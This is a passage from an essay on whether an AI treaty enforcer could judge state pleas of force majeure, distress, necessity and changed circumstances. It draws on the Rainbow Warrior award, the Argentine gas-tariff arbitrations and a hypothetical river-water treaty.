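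Under the same commentary, a state cannot invoke force majeure if its own neglect caused the situation, even if nobody intended the harm. In one of its examples, from 1906, a bullet from a French warship mortally wounded an officer on the USS *Chattanooga* as the American ship entered the Chinese harbour of Chefoo. The United States accepted that the death was an accident but argued that the French officers in charge of rifle practice should have taken precautions and stopped firing when the ship came into range. It obtained reparation.

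Suppose the upstream government had cut a road across the slope thirty years ago on sound advice, and geologists discovered only after the landslide that the road had loosened the soil. Its plea would probably succeed. The plea would probably fail if engineers had asked for drainage works every year and the ministry had ignored them, because the landslide would then have been foreseeable and the neglect serious. Real cases are likely to fall in between, such as when one engineer in eight was worried or the ministry paid for half the drainage. To decide such a case, someone has to read the ministry's files and judge what a reasonable government would have done with the same advice and budget.

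The result can also depend on which ground the government chooses, because the rules on self-induced change differ. Under Articles 61 and 62, the state loses the plea if the impossibility or change resulted from its breach of an international obligation. Force majeure fails if the situation was due to the state's conduct, lawful or not. Necessity, the excuse for protecting an essential interest from grave peril, fails if the state "contributed" to the situation, although the commission would disregard an incidental or peripheral contribution.

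Ten years of ignored warnings might therefore defeat pleas of force majeure and necessity but not a plea under Article 61, if no international rule required the upstream state to maintain its slopes. An AI enforcer that recorded only whether a change was self-induced would apply the wrong test to some pleas, because the finding it needs depends on the excuse.

Force majeure is also unavailable to a state that has assumed the risk. A state can assume the risk in the treaty, through its conduct or by a unilateral act, but the assumption must be unequivocal and directed towards the states to which it owes the duty. A treaty clause in which the upstream state guaranteed that the outlet would stay open, whatever happened to the slope, would be enough, but an upstream minister's statement to his own parliament that the slope was safe would not. States can also give up force majeure by agreement,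 so the parties to a treaty with an AI enforcer could reduce in advance the number of pleas it would have to judge.

### Debts

Disputes over money most clearly show the difference between an obligation that is impossible to perform and one that is only burdensome. The Ottoman Empire owed Russia compensation for losses that Russian subjects had suffered in the war of 1877–78, and it paid late. Russia claimed interest for the delay. The Ottoman government argued that the extremely difficult state of its finances had been force majeure. The *Russian Indemnity* tribunal ruled on the dispute in 1912.

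The tribunal agreed that international law recognises the excuse, and Russia conceded that a treaty duty may weaken if performing it would be "self-destructive". But the tribunal considered the sum due to the Russian claimants, about six million francs, relatively small. It thought it a "manifest exaggeration" to suppose that paying the sum, or borrowing to pay it, would have endangered the Ottoman Empire's existence. The Ottoman government still did not have to pay the interest, because the tribunal found that Russia had in effect given it up in earlier correspondence.

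The commission notes that the Ottoman plea looked more like necessity than force majeure. The empire was able to pay, but argued in effect that the cost would have been too great. In 1929, the Permanent Court of International Justice also accepted force majeure as a principle but rejected it on the facts in two cases about government bonds, *Serbian Loans* and *Brazilian Loans*. Debtors have sometimes done better by negotiating. While carrying out the 1933 award in *Forests of Central Rhodopia*, Greece and Bulgaria agreed that very serious financial difficulties could justify changing the original method of payment.

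A government short of money can usually raise taxes, borrow or cut other spending, and payment is not materially impossible as long as it can do one of these. The arbitrators in 1912 considered borrowing for this reason. An AI system might be good at comparing the debt with the treasury's reserves and the cost of a loan. Whether a payment would endanger a state's existence is harder to calculate, because it also depends on what the population will tolerate and whether the government can survive the cuts.

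### The *Rainbow Warrior* agents

The most instructive case on these excuses concerns two French agents held prisoner on an island. In July 1985, French secret agents sank the *Rainbow Warrior*, a Greenpeace ship, with two explosive charges in Auckland harbour. Fernando Pereira, a Dutch citizen, drowned. Two of the agents, Major Alain Mafart and Captain Dominique Prieur, pleaded guilty to manslaughter and wilful damage, and a New Zealand court sentenced them to ten years in prison.

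France wanted the agents back, but New Zealand would not let them go free. The two governments asked the UN Secretary-General for a binding ruling, which he gave in July 1986. France had to apologise and pay seven million dollars, and the agents had to spend three years at a French military base on Hao, an isolated island in French Polynesia. Under the agreement that followed, they could not leave the island "for any reason except with the mutual consent of the two Governments".

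In December 1987 a French army doctor on Hao reported that Mafart had stabbing abdominal pains and needed tests unavailable on the island. On a Saturday morning, Wellington time, France asked New Zealand to consent to a flight due to leave Hao on Sunday. About four hours later New Zealand asked to fly its own doctor there first. About sixteen hours after that, France replied that foreign aircraft could not land at the base. New Zealand then proposed sending the doctor through Tahiti. France objected that this might take days, described the situation as one "of force majeure", and flew Mafart to Paris without New Zealand's consent.

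New Zealand took the matter to arbitration. The three arbitrators quickly rejected force majeure in their award, *Case concerning the difference between New Zealand and France* (1990), published in the Reports of International Arbitral Awards. The test was absolute and material impossibility, and a circumstance that made performance harder or more burdensome did not meet it. France could have kept Mafart on Hao but decided not to because it thought the risk to his health was too high.

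#### What distress covered

The arbitrators then considered distress, a related excuse that now appears in Article 24 of the Articles on State Responsibility. It applies when a person acting for the state has no other reasonable way of saving their own life or the lives of people in their care. The usual example is a pilot who enters foreign airspace to escape a storm. The pilot could obey the law by staying out, but nobody can reasonably demand that sacrifice.

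The tribunal accepted that distress could apply to a medical evacuation on three conditions. The emergency had to be extremely urgent, and either New Zealand had to recognise it promptly afterwards or France had to demonstrate it clearly. France also had to try in good faith to obtain New Zealand's consent, and to return the agent to Hao as soon as the emergency was over.

A majority of the tribunal held that flying Mafart to Paris was not a breach. A doctor sent by New Zealand examined him there on the day he arrived. The doctor agreed that Mafart needed tests that were unavailable on Hao and did not think Mafart was pretending, but considered it "highly arguable" whether an emergency evacuation was necessary. Two months later, the same doctor and a colleague reported no evidence that Mafart had been about to suffer an intestinal obstruction when he left the island. They added that the long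 flight to Paris would have been dangerous if he had been. The arbitrators called this "post-facto wisdom" and gave it little weight in judging the December decision to evacuate him.

The tribunal did rely on that second report, dated 12 February 1988, for a different purpose. It showed that the emergency was over, so France committed a material and continuing breach by keeping Mafart away from Hao from that day on. France had argued that under its military rules he was medically unfit to serve overseas. The tribunal replied that the agreement required him only to be on Hao, not to serve there.

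France had no excuse for removing Prieur, who left in May 1988. She was pregnant, France said she needed a medical examination, and she wanted to see her dying father. According to the commission's account of the award, neither her life nor the child's was in danger, and excellent medical facilities were nearby. Distress does not excuse a breach made for compassionate reasons, even though many people would sympathise more with her reasons than with France's handling of Mafart.

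The commission was uneasy about how far the tribunal had gone even for Mafart, whose condition may not have been life-threatening. It limited Article 24 to threats to life because it was unsure where to set the lower limit if lesser risks could qualify. France might therefore have lost on every point under the present text.

#### The evidence available at the time

An AI enforcer ruling on the weekend of the flight would have had much less evidence than the arbitrators did. The only medical opinion came from a French army doctor, and France had just refused to let a New Zealand plane land. A system trained to detect evasion could easily have classified the refusal as an attempt to hide something. The arbitrators, who had two years of correspondence and medical reports, concluded that France had not banned the landing to obstruct New Zealand, and that neither government was to blame for the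 failure to examine Mafart on Hao.

But the tribunal held that the agents' three-year term had ended in July 1989, nine months before it ruled, so it publicly declared France's breaches without ordering the agents back to Hao. A penalty in February 1988, when the excuse expired, might have led France to return Mafart to the island. To impose one, the enforcer would have had to choose between doctors who disagreed about whether he still needed to be near a large hospital.

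### Necessity

Distress covers danger to people. When the state's own interests are in danger, the relevant excuse is necessity, under Article 25 of the Articles on State Responsibility. The act must be the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent peril, and it must not seriously impair an essential interest of the states to which the duty is owed or of the international community as a whole. The state also cannot rely on necessity if the obligation rules out that excuse.

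A state that pleads force majeure claims that it had no choice, whereas one that pleads necessity admits that it could have performed but argues that doing so would have caused too much harm. If a drought left the upstream state able to release 100 units only by cutting off drinking water to its capital, its plea would be necessity. That plea could fail if the downstream state's capital relied on the same river for drinking water, because necessity also takes the downstream state's interests into account. Force majeure involves no such comparison, because a state whose outlet will not pass the water has no options to weigh.

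Governments have good reason to distrust the plea of necessity. Germany used it in 1914 to justify occupying Luxembourg and Belgium, which the International Law Commission describes as perhaps the classic abuse. But nobody protested in 1967 when Britain bombed the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian tanker that had run aground outside British waters, to burn the oil that threatened the Cornish coast. Britain offered no legal justification, but it stressed the extreme danger and said that everything else had failed. In 1990, the *Rainbow Warrior* tribunal called the commission's draft article on necessity controversial. In 1997, the International Court of Justice accepted necessity as part of customary law in *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros*, though only in exceptional cases.

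The Court also rejected Hungary's plea of necessity. It was not convinced that abandoning the Danube project was Hungary's only option, since Hungary might have dealt with the dangers by other means. Under Article 25, a state cannot plead necessity if other lawful means are available, even if they cost more or are less convenient. The Court found that Hungary had helped to bring about the situation it relied on, and held that a state pleading necessity cannot be the sole judge of whether its plea meets the conditions.

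The required peril lies in the future, so experts will often disagree about it. The Court accepted that a distant danger may count as imminent if it is shown to be certain and inevitable. The commission would also accept some uncertainty, as long as the evidence reasonably available at the time clearly establishes the peril. A good forecasting model could help assess the peril, but it would help less in deciding which of a state's interests are essential. Arbitrators who applied the same conditions to Argentina's economic collapse of 2001 disagreed on the result.

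### When the excuse ends

Under Article 27 of the Articles on State Responsibility, an excused duty revives once the circumstance that excused it ends, without a new agreement or a decision by the other side. France's duty to keep Mafart on Hao revived this way in February 1988.

How to resume performance may still be unclear. If the upstream state's outlet reopens in September, it must release 100 units that month, but Article 27 does not determine whether it must also make up the water it failed to deliver in July and August. The parties would have to settle this in the treaty or negotiate it afterwards.

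The commission left room for compensation because a state could otherwise protect itself at the expense of an innocent neighbour. Hungary accepted that necessity would not free it from compensating its partner. Article 27 refers only to material loss, which is narrower than the damage a state must answer for after a breach, and the commission did not specify when compensation is due. It left that for the state invoking the excuse to settle with the affected states, along with the amount.

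The case for compensation seems stronger when a state is excused by necessity than by force majeure. A government that keeps water for its own capital has chosen to let its neighbour bear the loss, while one with a blocked outlet had no choice. The treaty would need to tell an AI enforcer how to calculate compensation, because general international law provides no formula.

### The four grounds compared

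The table includes fundamental change of circumstances for comparison and leaves out the exclusions for a state's own conduct.

| Ground | Threshold | Effect on the treaty | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervening impossibility (Article 61) | Permanent disappearance or destruction of an object indispensable to performance | A party may end the treaty, or only suspend it if the impossibility is temporary | Permanent after termination; otherwise until performance is possible again |
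| Fundamental change of circumstances (Article 62) | Unforeseen change in an essential basis of consent that radically transforms the remaining obligations | A party may end or suspend the treaty | Permanent after termination; otherwise while the changed circumstances last |
| Force majeure (Article 23) | Irresistible force or unforeseen event that makes performance materially impossible | None; the treaty stays in force, but the failure to perform is not wrongful | While the force or event prevents performance |
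| Necessity (Article 25) | Only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent peril, without seriously impairing another essential interest | None; the treaty stays in force, but the failure to perform is not wrongful | While the peril leaves no other way |

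## Why checking compliance does not decide an excuse

Setting the landslide aside, suppose the border gauges again read 70 units in July, when the treaty requires 100. At least three different sequences of events could explain that reading.

- Drought: only 70 units reach the dam all month. The reservoir is already empty after two dry years, and the upstream state releases everything that arrives.
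- Cities: 130 units reach the dam, and the state keeps 60 of them for its cities.
- Power sales: forecasters warned in April of a summer drought. The state ran its turbines hard through May and June anyway, to sell electricity abroad, and the water crossed the border too early for the downstream farmers to use. By July the reservoir is empty, 70 units arrive, and the state releases them all.

The law would probably treat these cases differently. In the drought, releasing 100 units was materially impossible, so force majeure should cover the shortfall. The state that supplied its cities could have released 100 units and kept 30. It can plead only necessity, which depends on how badly its cities and its neighbour each needed the other 30. After the power sales, full performance in July was as impossible as in the drought, but the state had caused this against advice, so it would probably lose.

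Compliance verification finds the same 30-unit shortfall in all three cases, from a gauge reading of 70. The law excuses the shortfall caused by drought but not the one caused by power sales. An enforcer that uses only the gauge reading must give the same answer on the excuse in all three cases, so it will get at least one of them wrong.

A gauge above the dam would help by showing that 130 units arrived and that the state kept some for its cities. It would not distinguish the drought from the power sales, because in both cases 70 units entered an empty reservoir and 70 left it. The turbine logs and the forecasters' archive would distinguish them, but even with the whole physical record, the enforcer might still lack an answer. Selling the water was reckless if the forecasters had put the chance of drought at 90 per cent, and ordinary management if they had put it at 5 per cent. General international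 law sets no threshold, so at 40 per cent somebody has to judge whether the sale was reckless.

### What instruments can and cannot settle

The elements of the four doctrines raise five kinds of question, and better instruments help with some far more than with others.

| Kind of question | Elements that raise it | What better instruments would add |
|---|---|---|
| Measurable fact | Whether the dam still exists; whether the outlet can pass 100 units; how far the lake's outflow has fallen since signature | Nearly the whole answer |
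| Causation | Whether the drought produced the shortfall; whether the state's own conduct produced the situation | Much of the answer, together with a model of what would otherwise have happened |
| What the parties agreed or would have agreed | Whether a circumstance was an essential basis of consent; whether the parties foresaw the change; whether a state took on the risk | Little, because the evidence is in archives, if it exists |
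| Degree without a scale | Whether a change is "fundamental", a peril "grave", an interest "essential" or a contribution "substantial" | The quantity, but not how much is enough |
| Who should bear a risk | How much care a state owes its neighbour before a drought; whose need comes first; who pays for the loss | The facts to weigh, but not the weights |

AI could improve most on present practice in determining causation. A model of the river could simulate the summer of the power sales with the turbines running normally. If the simulated reservoir still held 50 units in July, the sales caused the shortfall. Engineers could test the model against other years and state its margin of error. The question is harder when causes combine. Suppose the reservoir would have held only 20 units, so the state would have fallen 10 short whatever it did. The model can divide the missing water between the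 weather and the turbines, but it cannot determine whether the state's share was large enough to forfeit the excuse.

Better measurement can settle a question about a hidden fact, such as how much water entered the reservoir, but not a question of degree. If the enforcer knows that the lake's outflow has fallen by 60 per cent and must decide whether this radically transforms the duty, measuring the lake further will not help, because the drafters did not set a numerical threshold, such as 50 or 75 per cent.

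Agreement on the facts and quantities does not settle which state bears the risk. If both capitals need the same 30 units for drinking water, hospital records and population figures could show in detail how each would be harmed without it. Whoever rules on the plea must still decide whether the treaty gave the downstream capital first claim to that water, or whether the upstream state may supply its own people first and pay compensation later.

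A single element can raise several of these questions. An enforcer applying the "only way" condition of necessity could check whether tankers or a desalination plant might have supplied the upstream cities. But the International Law Commission's commentary does not specify how slow or unreliable an option can be before it stops being an alternative.

### One crisis before five tribunals

If the facts settled excuses, tribunals that heard about the same events should have reached the same result. Argentina's economic crisis of 2001–2002 comes close to testing this. During the 1990s Argentina pegged the peso to the dollar and brought foreign investors into its gas industry, promising them tariffs calculated in dollars and adjusted to an American price index. In December 2001 the government limited bank withdrawals, dozens of people died in riots, and the president resigned. An emergency law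 in January 2002 ended the dollar tariffs, and gas prices stayed frozen in pesos, which had lost much of their value.

American companies claimed compensation from Argentina under its 1991 investment treaty with the United States. CMS, LG&E, Enron and Sempra had invested in gas companies, and Continental Casualty owned an insurer whose savings had shrunk. In each case Argentina pleaded necessity under customary law and also relied on Article XI of the treaty, which preserves each state's right to take measures "necessary" for public order or its essential security interests.

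The *CMS* tribunal rejected both pleas in 2005. In October 2006, the *LG&E* tribunal excused Argentina for everything it did from 1 December 2001 to 26 April 2003, but the *Enron* and *Sempra* tribunals rejected both pleas in 2007. Continental Casualty lost all but one of its claims in 2008. The company had asked for 112 million dollars and won 2.8 million plus interest, according to Vis-Dunbar (2008), *Continental Casualty Company v. the Argentine Republic*.

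#### Different readings of the treaty

Part of this split came from the treaty's wording. Article XI does not define "necessary" or "essential security interests". The *Enron* and *Sempra* tribunals applied the strict conditions of customary necessity, so Argentina's treaty plea failed along with its customary one. The *Continental* tribunal considered this a mistake. It reasoned in its award that custom is strict because a state can plead necessity against almost any obligation, whereas Article XI limits only the obligations in one treaty. It traced the clause through older American treaties to world trade law, and it took the meaning of "necessary" from trade cases.

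An additional sentence in Article XI could have prevented this disagreement, and a more disciplined method of interpretation might have too. Desierto argues in *Necessity and "Supplementary Means of Interpretation" for Non-Precluded Measures* that the *CMS*, *LG&E*, *Sempra* and *Continental* awards all lack an adequate method under the Vienna Convention's rules. An AI system that applied one method consistently would at least have interpreted the clause the same way in all five cases.

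All five tribunals rejected Argentina's argument that Article XI left each state to judge for itself what its security required, subject only to good faith. They did so largely because the text lacks the words that other treaties use to reserve such a decision to the state.

#### Different judgments of the same events

After considering Article XI, the *LG&E* tribunal also went through the customary test that the *CMS* and *Sempra* tribunals applied, and it reached the opposite conclusion from theirs on each contested condition.

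| Condition of necessity | *CMS* and *Sempra* | *LG&E* |
|---|---|---|
| Grave and imminent peril to an essential interest | A severe crisis, but not one that justified the plea | An extremely serious threat to the state's existence and its political and economic survival |
| Only way to protect that interest | Other policies were available | An economic recovery package was the only means, even if its details could have varied |
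| No contribution by the state | Argentina's own policies had contributed substantially | No serious evidence that Argentina had contributed |

Tribunals can agree on a fact and still disagree about what it shows. Nobody disputed that Argentina had five presidents within days. The *LG&E* and *Continental* tribunals listed the resignations among the signs that the state was near collapse. The *Sempra* tribunal cited the five presidencies as evidence of an orderly constitutional transition, and concluded that the constitutional order had not been about to fall.

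The *Sempra* tribunal heard from two economists on the causes of Argentina's crisis. Sebastián Edwards, for the investor, blamed mainly Argentina's policy mistakes and gave external shocks a limited role. Nouriel Roubini, for Argentina, thought external shocks had mostly triggered the crisis, but accepted that domestic deficits, debt and rigidities had contributed to the collapse of the currency system. They cited overlapping causes but disagreed about how much each one mattered. The tribunal concluded that the truth lay between the two accounts and ruled that Argentina's contribution was substantial enough to defeat its plea.

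A difference of law played some part here too. The *LG&E* tribunal expected the investors to prove that Argentina had contributed to the crisis, and they had not. *International Investment Law and the Host State's Power to Handle Economic Crises*, a commentary on the decision, argues that this put the burden of proof on the wrong side. A tribunal that agreed might have found against Argentina on contribution with the same evidence. But the burden of proof does not explain the disagreement about how grave the peril was.

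The tribunals also differed on who should bear the risk. Under Argentine law, which has its own doctrine of unforeseen hardship, the *Enron* tribunal found that the dollar tariffs existed to protect investors against such a crisis, and that the protection would make no sense if it lapsed when one occurred. The *LG&E* tribunal thought it would have been unreasonable to raise gas tariffs in line with an American index during the crisis, and it left the investors to bear their losses for almost seventeen months.

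The *LG&E* tribunal also had to judge when the emergency ended, and it chose the election of Néstor Kirchner as president. Argentina's legislature kept extending the emergency law, which was still in force when the tribunal ruled. An economist might instead have chosen the month in which output began to grow or unemployment fell below some level. An AI enforcer would need such a date to resume its penalties, and the total penalty would depend on the date chosen.

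#### How much weight the awards can bear

The five cases were not a controlled experiment, because the investors held different assets and each tribunal had its own witnesses and documents. The *LG&E* tribunal treated its customary analysis as support for its reading of Article XI and said that this analysis alone would not have established the defence. The awards were also not independent of one another, since two of the three *Sempra* arbitrators had already decided *CMS*.

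Albert Jan van den Berg sat on both the *LG&E* and *Enron* tribunals and joined decisions with opposite results about seven months apart. The *Sempra* arbitrators, who had studied the *LG&E* decision closely, said they disagreed with it partly on legal interpretation and partly on the assessment of the facts. They wrote that the *LG&E* tribunal had considered the situation "in a different light", and did not suggest that it had been missing any figures.

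### What the annulment committees did

Argentina asked for the annulment of all three awards against it. A committee that hears such a request can annul an award only on narrow grounds, such as a manifest excess of powers or a failure to give reasons. According to *CMS v. Argentina*, a case note from the International Institute for Sustainable Development, it cannot correct even a manifest error of law that it recognises.

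The *CMS* committee, which ruled in September 2007, included James Crawford, who had guided the Articles on State Responsibility to completion at the International Law Commission. IISD reports that the committee found two manifest errors in the tribunal's treatment of necessity but had to let that part of the award stand. It annulled only a separate ruling on Argentina's commitments to investors. The committee mainly criticized the tribunal for treating two questions as one. Article XI determines whether the treaty's obligations apply to a measure at all, whereas customary necessity matters only once a state has breached an obligation that does apply.

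Two later committees went further. Johnson's *Awards and Decisions* records that one committee annulled the *Sempra* award on 29 June 2010. According to Mahla, it found that the tribunal had made a fundamental error in identifying and applying the law, and considered this a manifest excess of powers. Another committee annulled the *Enron* award a month later. According to Mondaq, it did so because the tribunal had relied on an economist's opinion and made no legal findings of its own on whether Argentina's measures were the only way or whether Argentina was at fault.

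The *Enron* annulment is the most relevant to an AI enforcer. An economist can list the policies that were open to Argentina in 2001 and estimate how well each would have worked. But "only way" could mean that no other policy existed, or that no other policy would have worked nearly as well. "Contributed" could cover any causal role or only blameworthy conduct. Until someone chooses between these meanings, even a perfect economic model does not yield a ruling, whether an economist or an AI runs it.

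The committees also disagreed about their own powers. Mondaq notes that the *CMS* committee's decision implies that no legal error, however bad, justifies annulment, while the later two left that possibility open. None of the three replaced the tribunals' view of the crisis with its own, so the annulments corrected how the tribunals handled the law without settling whether the crisis had been grave enough to excuse the breach.

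### Exceptions, standards and gaps in contracts

The philosopher H. L. A. Hart described the structure of such disputes in his 1949 essay *The Ascription of Responsibility and Rights*. He argued that no list of conditions is always sufficient for a valid contract. A contract that meets the usual conditions, such as offer and acceptance, is valid unless a defence such as fraud, duress or insanity applies. Hart called such concepts defeasible, a term from property law, where a later event can defeat an interest in land.

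A finding that a state breached a treaty is defeasible, meaning that new facts can overturn it. Suppose a state must release 100 units of water and the gauge reads 70. That establishes a breach unless an excuse applies, and the excuse has exceptions of its own. A drought would excuse the shortfall, but not if turbine logs show that the state emptied its reservoir in spring. There would again be no breach if a letter showed that the downstream government had consented to the early release and a smaller flow in July. Each of these facts reverses the conclusion without changing the gauge reading, so greater confidence in the reading does not bring the enforcer closer to a final answer.

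Hart's point explains why an excuse remains a separate question after compliance has been checked. It doesn't explain why that question is often harder, because an exception can be as measurable as the rule. For example, a trigger clause can relax the duty when a reservoir falls below a stated level.

The economist and legal scholar Louis Kaplow offered an explanation for this difficulty in *Rules versus Standards* (1992). He distinguished rules from standards by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide a rule's content before anyone acts, as with a speed limit of 55 miles an hour. With a standard, such as a ban on driving at an excessive speed, the person applying it decides much of the content afterwards. Rules take more effort to write but less to apply, so they suit situations that recur often, while standards suit rare and varied ones.

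This fits treaties well. The two river states will need to know the amount due 600 times over fifty years, so it is worth agreeing on a number. A radical change of circumstances may happen once or never, in a form that neither side can describe in advance. It takes less work to write "radically transform" and have someone decide whether it applies if the question ever comes up. Vague excuses are therefore often a sensible choice, not a drafting failure. But the parties have put off part of the decision, so until someone applies the standard, there is no complete threshold to compare an instrument's readings against.

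Economists have studied a related problem, incomplete contracts, since the 1980s. Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore, among others, asked how people should arrange their dealings when they cannot write a contract for every event. Contracts have gaps partly because people cannot foresee everything, and partly because some facts are observable but not verifiable, which means that both parties know them but neither can prove them to a court. For example, engineers on both sides of the border may know that the upstream ministry neglected the dam, but the downstream government can't base a claim on this if its only evidence is gossip and long experience of that ministry.

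Tamper-proof sensors, satellite images and an AI that can read a ministry's maintenance files would make many observable facts verifiable, and states could then write treaties around them. Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole showed in 1999 that, under strong assumptions, a contract can induce the parties to reveal what they know without such evidence, by penalizing lies. But both remedies only help with facts the parties know. The two governments may know every detail of the power sales and still sincerely disagree about whether a 40 per cent chance of drought should have stopped the sales.

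### Predicting what the parties would have agreed

A supporter of AI enforcement might reply that much of the judgment in these cases consists of filling gaps in the treaty. A very capable AI could read the negotiating records, thousands of comparable treaties and everything known about the two governments, and estimate what they would have written if someone had described the power sales to them before they signed. Whether the state should have kept the water would then be a factual question about a hypothetical negotiation, which an AI could answer more or less accurately.

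This objection has some force. Negotiators leave evidence of what they cared about, and a system that had read all of it might judge better than any arbitrator which circumstances were essential to the parties' consent. Researchers could test the system by withholding the later amendments to old treaties and asking it to predict them. If it did well, its estimates would deserve weight on whether the parties foresaw a change and whether their consent depended on the circumstances that changed.

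However, the hypothetical negotiation may have no single outcome. If each side would have wanted the other to bear the risk of drought, the result would have depended on who was more eager to sign that year, or there might have been no treaty. Diplomats sometimes leave a point vague because they know they disagree about it. In such a case, the system should predict a range of possible terms, and choosing which one to enforce would require the same judgment as before. Testing the system on real amendments would also overstate its accuracy, since they include only cases where the parties reached agreement.

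It is also unclear whether an excuse legally depends on what the parties would have agreed. Article 62 is an objective rule, not an implied term, and necessity concerns peril and the interests of other states, whatever the parties would have bargained for. Two governments could agree to let an AI's prediction of their hypothetical bargain decide every plea. The prediction would then bind them because they had agreed to it, much as they might agree to accept an arbitrator's view, and they would have delegated the judgment to the AI. High accuracy makes that delegation more attractive, but does not by itself make the prediction a legal ruling.

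Predicting what a tribunal would decide also fails to settle whether a state should be excused. In early 2007, a well-calibrated forecast for the next claim against Argentina would have given a probability that depended heavily on who the arbitrators were. An investor could have used that probability to decide whether to settle, but an enforcer could not have used it to determine whether Argentina deserved to be excused.

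### Interpretation in compliance checking

The other objection is that checking compliance takes more than reading a gauge. Suppose that the upstream state releases all 100 units in one night, as a flood that the downstream state cannot store, or that the water arrives full of mine waste. The meter reads 100 in either case, but whether the state performed depends on what the treaty means by a release of water, which an enforcer has to interpret. *Treaty-Following AI* assumes that interpretation is necessary. Maas and Olasunkanmi consider having AI agents apply the Vienna Convention's ordinary rules, under which a treaty is interpreted in good faith, based on the usual meaning of its words, their context and the treaty's purpose. They also consider an alternative, in which treaties have special interpretive rules and their own bodies to settle disputes.

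The Argentine cases strengthen the objection. The investment treaty's main duty is to give investors "fair and equitable treatment", a standard the *Enron* tribunal admitted was not very clear or precise. If the *CMS* committee was right that Article XI limits the treaty's obligations, the gravity of the crisis helped determine what the treaty required, so a tribunal had to judge it before finding any breach. A duty can therefore be as vague as any excuse, and an excuse can depend on a measurement as precise as a reservoir level.

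The best reply is that states can usually settle questions about a numerical duty early and then reuse the answer. The two governments can agree where the gauge stands, how evenly the water must flow and how clean it must be. If they forget something, the problem is likely to surface within the first few months, and the amended rule will work for decades. States can do much less of this with excuses, because the events behind them are rare and differ from one another. A ruling on a landslide in 2030 may help little in judging a cyberattack on the dam in 2055.

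This reply makes the difference one of degree, which depends on how the parties drafted the treaty. Checking compliance can require judgment. But when a treaty's duties are numerical, instruments can establish almost everything about performance and still leave much of an excuse undecided, because the excuse also depends on a threshold or an allocation of risk that nobody has chosen yet. An AI enforcing such a treaty could do most of its monthly work without making a contested judgment, and would need to make one only when a state pleaded an excuse. If the treaty instead promised fair treatment or cooperation in good faith, the AI would have to make such a judgment every month.

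## The view that only excuses written as measurable triggers should count

The simplest instruction for an AI enforcer is to apply the treaty's text and reject any excuse it does not contain. The parties decide in advance which hardships will relax a duty, write each one as a trigger clause, and accept the agreed penalty for every other shortfall. An upstream state with a blocked outlet would owe the penalty for the missing 30 units unless a trigger clause covered blocked outlets. The treaty would also have to expressly exclude the general legal grounds of excuse, which would otherwise still apply.

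English courts treated private contracts this way for about two centuries. In *Paradine v. Jane* (1647), a tenant refused to pay rent because Prince Rupert's army had driven him off the land during the Civil War. The court made him pay, reasoning that he could have provided for this in the lease. Courts began to relax the rule in 1863 with *Taylor v. Caldwell*, in which a music hall burned down before the concerts it had been rented for and the court excused the owner.

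### The case for a strict enforcer

A strict rule lets both sides plan. The downstream irrigation board can read the same gauge as the enforcer and see that the duty is about to fall, so it can tell farmers to plant less. If the enforcer heard open-ended pleas, the board would also have to guess what the upstream government might argue and whether it would succeed.

Strictness also leaves less room for pretexts. It took over a year for a tribunal to reject India's grounds for putting the Indus Waters Treaty in abeyance. A strict enforcer would not have considered any of them, because none is a measurement specified in the treaty. Governments would also have little reason to hire lawyers, or use AI systems, to write persuasive pleas.

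The argument is strongest when nobody can defy the enforcer. States can ignore a court that misjudges a plea, as India has ignored its tribunal, but they could not ignore an AI with its own means of punishment. They therefore have good reason to want to know everything it might do beforehand. If the enforcer's decision depends on two gauge readings, engineers from both countries can test it on every plausible combination before their governments hand over any power. They cannot do this if the decision depends on a phrase such as "radically transform".

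The strict view still relies on human judgment, but negotiators exercise it before the treaty starts, and their governments consent to the result. The negotiators are not impartial, since the upstream state knows it is upstream, but neither side is yet trying to avoid paying a particular penalty.

Two states have partly rejected open-ended excuses. According to the United Nations, Argentina declared when it ratified the Vienna Convention in December 1972 that it did not accept an unforeseen fundamental change of circumstances as a ground for terminating or withdrawing from a treaty. Chile ratified in 1981 and declared that the rule did not apply to it. It cited the "immutability of treaties" but preserved states' right to agree on rules that modify this principle, which is close to the strict view.

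These declarations do not reject all unwritten excuses. Neither mentions impossibility or force majeure, and a reservation to the convention does not by itself remove a rule of customary law. Argentina later pleaded necessity, which was consistent with its declaration because necessity is a separate ground. But the plea shows that a government can reject one open-ended excuse and later want another.

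### Thresholds, indexes and dates

Drafters who want to avoid open-ended excuses can use a threshold, which changes the duty when a measurement crosses a set level, or an index, which makes the duty vary continuously with a measurement. For example, an index could require the upstream state to release 80 per cent of whatever enters its reservoir, so that both states share the loss in a dry year.

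However, an index can itself cause hardship. During Argentina's crisis, a strict enforcer would have kept raising gas tariffs in line with the American price index, which the *LG&E* tribunal thought would have been unreasonable.

A sunset date either ends the treaty or requires the parties to decide its future. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 required a conference after 25 years in force to decide how long it should continue, and in 1995 the parties extended it indefinitely. At a review date, the parties meet to update the numbers while the treaty continues. The treaty should specify that the old numbers stand if the parties cannot agree, because otherwise a state could escape its duty by refusing to agree. Duties to renegotiate and priced exit go further and belong to a different view.

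AI could make it practical for states to write far more exhaustive treaties than they do now because, as *Treaty-Following AI* points out, AI agents can search very long documents quickly. Maas and Olasunkanmi, who wrote the paper, suggest obligations specific to a single military base or submarine cable, automated triggers for different thresholds, and advance answers to likely attempts to exploit the text. They also propose rules for future technology that would take effect only when clearly described conditions arose. For instance, a river treaty might reduce a state's obligation once desalinated water costs less than a stated price.

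This would shift Kaplow's trade-off between rules and standards, because rules would take less work to write. If AI systems can draft a thousand contingencies and simulate ten thousand years of river flow to find the gaps, rules become worthwhile for rarer events. But Maas and Olasunkanmi warn that negotiators may be short of time, staff or agreement, and that a longer text can contain more ambiguities and contradictions. They also accept that no treaty can cover every contingency, and suggest a special arbitral body for the rest, which a strict enforcer would not have.

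### A trigger clause for the river treaty

Suppose that an average of 1,500 units a year flowed into the upstream reservoir between 1991 and 2020, and the two states fix that figure as their historical mean. They agree on this clause:

> In any month when inflow over the previous twelve months was below 80 per cent of the historical mean, the upstream state owes 70 units instead of 100.

The threshold is 1,200 units, the total of twelve monthly releases of 100. If a year's inflow is below that, the upstream state could not meet the full duty from that inflow alone. After a year with 1,150 units of inflow, the enforcer lowers the monthly duty to 70 without the upstream government having to plead anything.

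The clause has a weakness near the threshold. If twelve-month inflow is 1,210 units, the state owes 100 units a month, but at 1,199 it owes 70. The state could divert 11 units before they reach the gauge and owe as much as 360 units less over the following year. A sliding scale would remove this jump.

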